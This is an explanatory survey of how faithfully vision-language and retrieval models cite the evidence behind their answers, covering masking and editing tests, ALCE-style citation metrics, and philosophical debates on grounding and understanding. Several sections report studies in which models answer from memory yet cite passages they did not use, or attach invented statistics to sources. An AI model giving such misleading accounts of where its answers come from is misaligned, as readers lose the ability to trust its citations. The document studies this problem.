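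### Masking regions in larger models

In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (December 2025), Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues tested larger models with a method called Contrastive Region Masking. Like FPVG, it takes the important regions from a dataset's annotations, not from the model's own citations. It hides those regions and compares the model's written reasoning, step by step, with what the model wrote about the original picture. The pictures come from VisArgs, a collection of images that make an argument, such as advertisements.

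The table shows how often the final answer changed, in per cent, when the researchers hid an annotated region or a random one.

| Model | Annotated region | Random region | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.8 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 75.7 | 55.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 58.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.7 | 75.5 | 10.2 |

Chaturvedi and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the most sensitive to masking and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most stable. But the results with random masks suggest that most of Qwen's changes would have happened wherever the black box was, and that Gemini's answers depended most on the annotated regions in particular.

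These percentages aren't comparable with the losses in the cite gap. An answer counted as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold, so a correct answer in different words could still count. The results for reasoning steps are even harder to use, because at least one of Gemini's steps changed in 79% of cases whether an annotated region or a random one was hidden. The paper's text and tables disagree on some other figures, so small differences between the models are unreliable.

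Masking has a much larger effect when a question is about one small detail. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a model on V\*, a benchmark of such questions about high-resolution images. Hiding random regions lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 77.7%, while hiding the regions that received most of its attention lowered it to 36.5%. The model had not cited these regions in its answer, but the result shows that masking can detect strong dependence.

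None of these masking studies tested a leading commercial model from 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024, and the cite gap results come from models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Neither set of results can show whether a current model's answers depend on the boxes it draws.

### Removing an object without leaving a black box

Covering part of an image with a black box can mislead a model as well as remove evidence. One picture in Chaturvedi and colleagues' study shows a boy on a sofa in a forest, looking at a panda that is using a laptop. With the panda hidden, a model changed its answer because it took the black rectangle for a television and concluded that the boy was watching it. A randomly placed mask corrects for this only on average, since a black rectangle against the trees might not resemble anything.

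A mask can also leave an object's shape visible, as in one of Lan and colleagues' experiments, where the black patch followed the object's outline.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead used an image editor to remove one object from each picture and fill in the background. As a control, the editor redrew the picture without removing anything. On 500 pictures, removing an object changed 9.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, and redrawing alone changed 3.6%. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Since redrawing changed some answers when it should have changed none, natural-looking edits need a control as much as black boxes do.

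The researchers discarded about 60% of the candidate edited pictures because the editor had changed too much or changed the wrong thing. Removing the object a question asks about can also make the question unanswerable. If the chipped mug is edited out of the kitchen, a model asked for its colour has no correct option among "blue", "red" and "green".

However a tester removes an object, the same evidence may remain elsewhere in the image. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a footballer's shirt, where the annotations mark only one player. Removing that player leaves teammates in the same shirt. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model didn't need that player, but it may still have used a teammate's shirt.

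### Answering from a crop of the cited region

Developers can build dependence into a system instead of testing for it afterwards. Some text models in ERASER have two parts, one that selects a passage and one that predicts the answer from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat these models as faithful by design, provided the two parts are independent. The design guarantees only that the prediction used no other text. The answer could still be a guess, and the design doesn't explain why the first part selected that passage.

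Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive-to-Reason*, use a looser version of this design for images. A model first draws boxes around the evidence for a question. The same model then receives enlarged crops of those boxes and writes the answer. It also receives the whole image with the boxes drawn on it, so it can still base its answer on other parts of the image, and the design only partly ensures that the answer depends on the cited regions.

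The design does improve accuracy on questions about small details. Before any further training, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 81.7% on V\* when it answered directly and 89.0% with the two stages. After training for both stages, it scored 93.2%.

Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the model only to draw better boxes, and used it for the first stage while leaving the second stage unchanged. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 80.4% to 82.4%. Since only the boxes had changed, the answers must have depended on them to some extent. Replacing the crops with others of the same size from elsewhere in the image would show how much.

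### Dependence and the written reasoning

Even a large cite gap doesn't show that a model reached its answer through the steps it wrote. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also hid the annotated evidence in CLEVRER from models that write no reasoning. The gap was 6.3 points for the untrained Qwen model and 6.7 to 11.9 points for trained versions, compared with 6.2 to 9.4 points for the models that wrote chains. The evidence mattered about as much with or without a chain, so the chain may list evidence that the model would have used anyway.

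In *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens*, Hodemon, Chaouch and colleagues (2026) report that their model usually answered correctly when its written steps were correct and incorrectly when they were flawed, with about 76% agreement in each case. They take this as a sign that the steps produce the answers, but easy questions would tend to have both correct steps and correct answers even if the steps had no effect on the answers. A model can also process the right region and describe it incorrectly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases in which a model's attention was on the right part of the image but its text gave the wrong attribute.

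The experiments with edited pictures suggest that reasoning written before an answer can be a less accurate guide to what the answer depends on than an explanation written afterwards. For each picture, the researchers measured how much removing an object changed the probabilities of the possible answers, then checked whether the model's text mentioned that object. Text that reflects what the answer depends on should mention objects more often when removing them causes a large change.

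The correlation between the two was positive but modest. On one set of questions, it averaged 0.30 for explanations written after the answer and 0.20 for reasoning written before it. On another, the averages were 0.26 and 0.13. All eight models showed a higher correlation for explanations written afterwards on both sets. This may be because a model that has already answered can mention only the objects that fit its answer, while reasoning written beforehand also covers objects that turn out not to matter.

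To test whether the written steps affect the answer, a tester has to change the steps and leave the picture unchanged. If the model has written that the chipped mug is blue, the tester can change "blue" to "red" and let the model continue. A model that still answers "blue" did not get its answer from that sentence. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used altered steps like this in training to discourage models from giving the correct answer after a false step, but they did not test whether the trained models' answers followed the steps.

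## Citations to passages of text

Language models can also cite the text they answer from, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system finds passages related to a question, and the model writes an answer with a passage number after each statement. Benchmarks such as DocAttriBench treat a document as an image and require a bounding box, but a RAG model only has to identify the passage, so trouble with coordinates can't lower its score. Anyone who can read the passage can check the citation.

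### An answer from memory with a citation

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers "1889" and cites passage 2. Three things could then be true: the tower opened in 1889, passage 2 gives that year, and the model got the year from passage 2.

A reader can check the year and the passage, but not where the model got its answer. Many texts about the tower include the year 1889, so the model may have written it from memory and then picked a passage that agreed. The answer and citation would have been the same if the model had taken the year from passage 2.

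The difference is harmless here, but a model that answers from memory could give last year's ticket price while citing a passage that lists this year's.

A tester can distinguish the two cases by changing "1889" to "1899" in all the passages and asking again. A model that relies on the passages should now answer 1899, and one that relies on memory will still answer 1889.

Models learn many such facts in training. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without search on 3,869 questions from search benchmarks. DeepSeek's answers exactly matched the reference on 36.7% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B's on 18.6%.

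### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, the benchmark behind the most common citation scores. It has 1,000 questions from each of three collections and divides its sources into passages of 100 words, which are short enough for people to check. An entailment model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, scores the citations:

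citation recall = supported statements ÷ all statements

citation precision = useful citations ÷ all citations

For recall, the entailment model processes all the passages cited for a statement together, and for precision, it evaluates each citation separately. A citation is useful if the cited passages together support the statement and the passage it points to either supports the statement alone or is necessary for the others to support it.

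Suppose a model writes three statements about the Eiffel Tower.

| Statement | What the cited passages contain | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889 | Passage 1 gives the year | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a world's fair | Passage 2 names the company, passage 3 names the fair, and passage 4 describes the view | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Workers repaint it about every seven years | Passage 5 describes the colour of the paint | No | 0 of 1 |

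Recall is 2 ÷ 3 = 67%, and precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. If the model had cited two passages that both gave the opening year, both citations would count, because ALCE allows extra sources for the same claim. *CiteEval* (2025) is stricter and lets a rater delete a redundant citation or replace it with a better source.

ALCE scores the correctness of answers separately from their citations, because a system could copy the first two sentences of the top search result, cite that passage and get almost perfect citation scores without answering the question.

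Low recall can mean that a good answer has too few citations, or that the answer is wrong and no passage could support it. *Citation Failure* (2025) separates these cases and reports that all the models it tested had difficulty when the evidence was spread over several documents. A yes/no verdict on support also misses differences of degree. If a passage reports that a drug may relieve headaches and the model writes that it does, the passage is relevant but the claim is too strong. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) tests for such overstatements.

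Recall and precision don't measure whether the model used the passages, as one of ALCE's experiments shows. ChatGPT answered questions without any passages, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, a method called post-hoc citation. On one collection, these answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% when ChatGPT had five passages to read. Citation recall was much lower, at 26.7% compared with 73.6%, but more than a quarter of the statements still counted as properly supported even though ChatGPT wrote them without the passages. A better search program would raise this figure without making the citations more faithful.

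*InsightRAG* (October 2026) applies ALCE's definitions to surveys of scientific literature, using a language model as the judge. The judge usually receives only the title or web address of a cited paper, so it can assess little more than whether the paper is on the right topic.

### How well current systems cite

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for six of the models, in per cent.

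| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Checking whether a cited page is on topic has the same weakness as a description score. A page about the Eiffel Tower is on topic for any claim about the tower, including a false one.

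The share of claims that were supported fell as the models searched more. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of pages on topic never fell below 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but their scoring may contribute. Unlike ALCE, it judges each page separately, so a claim that combines facts from two pages can be judged unsupported by both. Longer research probably produces more such claims. The scoring also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which the model may not have intended.

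Two studies of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, reached very different figures for how often citations support the summaries' claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 89% of 98,020 claims were consistent with the cited pages. No cited page mentioned another 7%, and a cited page contradicted 2.7%. Some of the unsupported claims were probably correct, because Google takes weather data from feeds that don't appear in the text of the pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined summaries on medical topics and found support for only 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. The first study compared each claim with every page the summary cited, while the medical study used only the text cited for that statement. The questions and the automatic judges also differed, so the gap may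 be weak evidence that medical summaries are worse.

AI research assistants divide the work among several components, each of which can introduce errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured citation recall for three leading open systems on 20 research tasks. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often attached invented statistics to sources that did not contain them. In MS-Agent's final reports, by contrast, only about 11% of the errors were invented content. Most were faulty citations, including some to the system's own internal notes, which readers can't look up.

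Text has an advantage over images because a system can quote it exactly. In AI-Q, only 3.8% of word-for-word excerpts were missing context they needed to be accurate, while 70.8% of the sampled sentences in its research notes, which combine several documents, had an error in content or citation. When Hirsch and colleagues had AI-Q write its final report from the excerpts instead of the notes, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% on 50 tasks. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but each recall figure has a standard error of about four points.

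More recent commercial systems also make citation errors. In September 2026, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gave citation-quality scores of 67 to Anthropic's research assistant (running Claude Opus 5), 64 to OpenAI's (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 33 to Google's (Gemini 3.7 Flash). The report's own system, a competitor, scored 65. These scores measure quality on a different benchmark and aren't comparable with citation recall.

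*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents. Of the 53 unsupported numbers it found, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. This error resembles a model choosing the red mug when the phrase describes the blue one. A reader who only checks that the number exists won't catch it.

Models cite papers much more accurately when they can search. *MagTrace* (2026) had a model report the magnetic properties of materials and cite papers for them. Its checks passed 42.5% of citations made from memory, 81.2% of those made after a single search and 86.7% of those made by a full search agent. Some papers cited from memory did not exist. Among those that existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of cases, compared with 5% after a single search.

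### Correct citations and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced the statement. They call it "post-rationalisation" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees. Post-hoc citation is unfaithful by design, since the answer exists before the search for its source begins. Citations that a model writes along with its answer may or may not be faithful.

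To look for post-rationalisation, the researchers tested Cohere's Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. The model answered questions from five passages. The researchers took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase conveys no fact on its own, so a model that cites the passages it used should not cite the altered passage because of it.

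Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated document, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still available.

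With relevant but previously uncited passages, this happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements in three Wikipedia-based collections and 2.9% in a collection of web texts. The control rate was zero because removing the planted words restores the original input.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Qwen2.5-7B had cited all of these before the researchers planted anything, so the planted words cannot explain why it cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its new answer. Without the control, those rates would look like strong evidence of post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% is hard to interpret. Their 57% doesn't have this problem, but the two studies also differ in the model, the length of the planted phrase and the way they count, so the gap between 57% and 14% doesn't measure a difference between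 the models.

Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B may have taken Ledger's name from the article and then chosen a passage to cite by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the cartoon summary contained the model's words after the change, so the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages. The test does show that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites.

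Training that rewards correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original, and the third was 3 points worse on the web texts. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. However, all the models worked from fixed passages, while the agents had learned to search for their own.

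van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other, to see which parts made it start a citation. Much depended on whether the same name occurred in the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that a model can choose its answer and its citation by partly separate processes. But the documents were single sentences, and the results come from one small model.

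### Removing or changing the passage

A tester can remove the cited passage and ask the question again, as ERASER does with sentences and the cite gap does with parts of a video. *ProvenAI* (2026) tested this with a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, removing ten accompanying documents one at a time. The model had answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Removing one of those two made little difference, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or which documents the model cited.

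As with pictures, a model may give the same answer after the cited passage is removed, because the fact appears elsewhere or because the model learned it in training. With text, a tester can do better than removal by replacing the fact with a false one, which leaves a natural sentence and avoids the side effects of editing a photograph.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method in November. They picked a number that occurred in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, changed it everywhere in the passages and asked again. They counted an answer with the new number as coming from the passages and one with the old number as coming from memory. The table shows the percentages for the four larger models.

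| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The models cited a passage about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so readers can't tell from a citation where an answer came from. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered from memory in only 1.2% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often.

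The figures depend on details of the method. An earlier version left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. The rate also depends on how far the year is changed. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the new year was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The higher figure partly measures resistance to implausible text, since a model that rejects an absurd date may well have read the passage.

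In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number from the passage but added that the source seemed wrong and gave the true number. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Excluding them, 56 of 280 answers (20%) came from memory.

The researchers also tested whether an entailment model could tell which answers came from memory, and it did no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation holds for ordinary use, where passage 2 does give 1889 and no check of support could reveal that the model hadn't used it. In the experiment, however, the cited passages no longer contained the number in the answer, and a careful reader would have noticed. The result therefore shows a weakness of the entailment model rather than a limit on all checks of support.

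Removing passages one at a time did only slightly better. It scored 54 to 67, depending on the model, at distinguishing answers the model took from memory from those it took from the passages, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 79.

Even these methods mostly detect what a model knows, which is a poor indicator of what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims without any passages, but when given altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those 220.

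## Whether finding the referent shows understanding

Suppose a model marks the right mug when asked for "the mug with the chipped rim", and its answers change when a tester hides that mug. Many people would say it understands the phrase. They judge whether a child knows the word "mug" in much the same way, by asking for the mug and seeing whether the child picks up the mug or the saucer.

This reasoning combines the claim that a model understands its words if it can find what they refer to with the claim that it doesn't understand them if it can't. Either claim could be true without the other, and the best-known arguments for tying understanding to reference mostly support the second.

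### Learning a language from a dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters the learner doesn't understand. Harnad thought this would be difficult for a person who already speaks another language and probably impossible for one who doesn't.

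A program that handles symbols purely by their shape is like the learner with no first language. People can interpret its output, but then the meaning comes from them, as with the marks in a book. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own.

In Harnad's proposed solution, the system first forms internal copies of what reaches its senses, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It then learns which features separate horses from things it could mistake for them, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Harnad suggested that neural networks could do this. Once the system has learned "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

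Harnad's account partly supports grounding tests. His behavioural test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, and marking the right mug covers part of that. But if a system can only apply names to things, he calls its set of names "an inert taxonomy". The system must also combine the names into statements, so it would have to do well at describing as well as locating. Harnad adds that passing would not guarantee that the system has subjective meaning, though he thinks no better evidence is possible if its abilities are as broad as a person's.

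### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation between forms and what speakers use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the set of pairs of an expression and a communicative intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Text alone supplies only the expressions, so in their view a model trained only on text has no way to learn which intents belong with them.

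Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in reply to similar messages. It couldn't build the catapult, since it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

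The octopus would also fail a grounding test, because it couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects. Bender and Koller give another example that is almost exactly such a test. A model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The tester then shows it a photograph, tells it that someone said "What a cute dog!", and asks it to mark what is cute. Nothing in its training would have prepared it for this.

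The story predicts that the octopus will fail to answer questions like the one about the catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to them. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that A might never detect. In this version, the octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning of their own, but the argument no longer predicts failure on any written test, so no such test could settle whether the argument is right.

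Bender and Koller's argument also doesn't apply to most multimodal models. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Models trained on captioned photographs or referring expressions have such data.

Their definition of understanding also requires more than finding the referent. In one of their examples, taken from Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". A listener who could mark Napoleon in any painting would still have to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat. Similarly, "that mug is chipped" may be a warning not to drink from it, and a box around the mug doesn't show whether the model took the sentence as a warning.

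### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) ask whether the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model computes with can be about anything outside language. They distinguish five kinds of grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "mug" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Mugs in the world |
| Sensorimotor | Internal representations of how mugs look and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "cup" and "handle" |
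| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "mug" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about mugs |

They consider referential grounding central because it is the only kind that connects representations to the world. The other kinds connect representations to more representations, which need a meaning too. They object to Harnad's solution for the same reason, since an internal picture of a mug is no more about mugs than the word is until something connects the picture to mugs. A network of related words could be consistent without fitting the world. Two speakers can settle on a shared meaning only if their thoughts already have meaning, and the entries in a database also need a meaning. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

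Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. The system must also have acquired or kept that state, through evolution or learning, because the information was useful. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. A neuron that evolved to detect edges misrepresents a blank wall if it fires at one, but smoke without fire misrepresents nothing, because smoke has no such history.

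They argue that a model trained only on text can meet both conditions. People who have handled mugs wrote the text, so the model has an indirect connection to mugs. Most people have the same kind of indirect connection to enriched uranium, and they can still talk about it. Developers often then train models on human judgements of their answers, including how accurate they are, so some internal states persist partly because they help the model get facts right. This step is open to question because people can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so the training may also favour states that make answers sound right.

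If the argument works, images are not necessary for referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that they aren't sufficient either. CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, learned to match photographs with their captions. In their view, this matching connects one set of vectors to another, and nothing in the training gives CLIP the function of representing the world correctly. They make the same point with an imaginary implant that records everything its wearers see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to continue such recordings would associate the word "mug" with the look and feel of mugs, but it would have access only to the recordings, as a language model has access only to text.

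The contrast between CLIP and a chatbot is less sharp than this suggests. A caption usually belongs with a photograph because it is true of what the photograph shows, so matching them correctly also depends partly on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot-control models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in a later post for the Brains Blog. Images are more than an extra input for these models, because their training connects what the system perceives and does with whether the action succeeds.

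A model's score on a grounding test doesn't show whether the model is grounded in this philosophical sense. A text-only model can't mark anything in a photograph, yet it might meet both conditions. A model that marks every mug correctly might represent only patterns of pixels, depending on how it learned to do so. Even meeting both conditions would not amount to understanding, as Coelho Mollo and Millière stress. For example, neurons that detect edges represent those edges without understanding anything about them.

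### When a model can't find the referent

People can understand "uranium" and "Napoleon" without access to the referents, so the claim that a model needs such access to understand a word is too strong if applied to people. Harnad's zebra example shows one way they can do this, since a person can learn a word from other words as long as some of those words connect to experience.

Text alone can also teach a model a lot about how things are related. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3, a text-only model, received a few colour names with the numbers that screens use to display them. It then did well at giving the numbers for other colour names. GPT-3 couldn't have marked the red mug in a photograph, but it had learned something about how red relates to orange and green. Such a model seems to have part of what people mean by understanding "red".

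A multimodal model may fail a grounding test mainly because it has trouble with coordinates, not language. Some open models can quote the passage that supports their answer but can't draw a box around it.

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, rejects the requirement and calls referential grounding a myth. He also rejects the "pointing game", in which a speaker shows what a word means by pointing at an example. He borrows an image from the philosopher William Rapaport, comparing the attempt to ground "cat" in the world to trying to supply a real cat with every dictionary. Pointing at a cat, he argues, connects the word only to the listener's internal representation of the cat, which widens the circle of representations without breaking it. That representation also keeps changing as the listener meets more cats. He further argues that no act of pointing could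 supply the meaning of "cat", because the word is a general term and each act involves one particular experience.

Havlík thinks words get their meaning from their relations to all the other expressions in a large body of language. Since language models capture these relations, he concludes that the models' understanding is real and not simulated. He thinks pointing is still useful for correlating language with the world and for checking that speakers agree.

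Havlík's objections count against the idea that pointing gives a word its meaning, but a grounding test doesn't depend on that idea. A tester who asks for the chipped mug is checking whether the model can already apply the phrase, however it learned to. If pointing reveals whether speakers agree, as he accepts, then a model that marks the red mug when someone wants the blue one has revealed a disagreement that matters to that person. His positive conclusion also needs further argument, because it assumes that using words appropriately in conversation amounts to understanding them, which Bender and Koller deny.

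### A box around a rabbit

Finding the referent may not show that a model understands the word, because of a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine described in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language sees a rabbit run past, hears a speaker say "gavagai", and writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at the rabbit means pointing at all of these, so it can't show which one the speaker means.

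A correct box is consistent with several readings of a phrase. If a model marks a white rabbit on a lawn when asked for "the rabbit", its box is also around an animal, a white thing and a pair of long ears. A tester can rule out some of these readings by changing the picture or the phrase.

| What the model may be responding to | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The most prominent thing in the picture | A small rabbit beside a large dog |
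| Any white thing | A brown rabbit beside a white cat |
| Any animal with long ears | A rabbit beside a hare |
| The ears alone | A request to outline the rabbit's exact shape |
| All the attached parts of a rabbit | None that asks only for a region |
| A brief stage in a rabbit's life | None that asks only for a region |

How much a correct choice shows about understanding depends mostly on the distractors, and it shows only that the model can tell the referent from the ones in the test. Harnad makes a similar point about learning. A system finds the features that separate a category from the alternatives it has met so far, so what it learns is provisional. A model that never confuses rabbits with dogs may still call a hare a rabbit. Success with a short list of options also proves little. In Havlík's example, a system that can choose only among three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds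 could produce "a red circle on the sea" by simple matching, without understanding the words.

A correct box may not show that the model distinguishes phrases with different meanings. If the only blue mug in a kitchen is also the only chipped one, the correct box is the same for "the blue mug" and "the chipped mug". To test whether the model tells the phrases apart, the tester needs a second photograph in which the chipped mug is red. The tester can also vary the phrase within a single photograph, asking for "the rabbit", "the rabbit's left ear" and "the grass behind the rabbit". If the model boxes each one correctly, it is using more than the word "rabbit".

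A false phrase, such as "the rabbit wearing a collar" when the rabbit has none, tests whether the model uses the whole description. When a description of a person was false, Qwen2.5-VL-72B often marked the same person anyway.

None of this excludes the last two readings in the table. Quine argued that asking how many rabbits there are would not settle the matter, even though one rabbit has many parts. The linguist also has to translate the words for "how many" and "the same", and could adjust those translations so that "gavagai" still meant rabbit parts. He concluded that speakers' behaviour does not determine what their words refer to, even among people who share a language. If he was right, this is no special reason to doubt that a model understands "rabbit", because the same problem applies to the person testing it.

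A more practical worry is that a model's categories differ from human ones in untested ways. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that help with prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. For example, a model's category "rabbit" might cover rabbits and certain fluffy slippers. Unlike the difference between rabbits and Quine's rabbit parts, this difference would show up in a test that included the right distractor.

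### Reference across a conversation

Most grounding tests pair one phrase with one region. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, calls this picture of reference "referential atomism" and argues that it is misleading. The word "Paris" contributes something different to a conversation about capitals, museums or Texas. People who follow the same explanation may imagine quite different things and still succeed in talking about the same subject.

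Nobody can inspect what another person has in mind, so Rhee looks at what people can do in public. Someone talking about Paris can tell it from Paris, Texas, accept a correction, put the same point in other words, and return to the subject later. Rhee calls the organised set of these dispositions a referential profile. Models could have a derived version of this profile, because the text they learn from records how people use, contrast and correct words. Rhee does not think this would give them human understanding.

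On this view, a correct box is one piece of evidence about a large pattern. A fuller test would continue the conversation after the model has marked the mug. The tester could call the mug "it", describe it in other words, show it from another side, or say "no, the other one". Wang and Rambow's matching tasks, which let models ask questions, come closer to this than a test with a single referring expression. The models in those tasks rarely revised a choice, a weakness that a test with one phrase and one box can't reveal.

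### Abilities and states

People use "understanding" to mean both a set of abilities and a state of mind that is supposed to lie behind them. In the first sense, it comes in degrees. A model may be able to find a mug from its colour but not from its position, or among two mugs but not among eight. Benchmarks can measure these abilities directly, but only for the phrases, pictures and answer formats they test. Bender and Koller recommend evaluating systems on several tasks because meaning isn't specific to any one task, so a system that has captured it should do well on many.

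A single success is usually more informative about a child than about a model. A child who can fetch the mug can generally also ask for it, drink from it and notice when it's missing. Models often have one ability without related ones. GLaMM, for example, could outline objects but rarely answered questions about them correctly. A high grounding score is therefore weak evidence about abilities that nobody has tested.

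Understanding as a state is harder to measure. The philosopher John Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. His answers would seem to come from a native speaker, even though he knew no Chinese. If that is possible, no score could prove that a system is in that state of understanding. Havlík, who believes that language models understand, concedes that there is no clear criterion for whether a system understands or only behaves as if it did. Philosophers also disagree about whether the state must be conscious.

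Experiments on a model's internal workings can answer part of this question. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models that developed an internal record of the position in a board game after training only on its moves. This record affected the moves the models predicted. Similar work on a multimodal model might show whether it has an internal state that stands for the chipped mug, and whether changing that state changes both the model's description and the box it draws. Searle's objection would remain, because his argument applies to any program, whatever its internal states represent.
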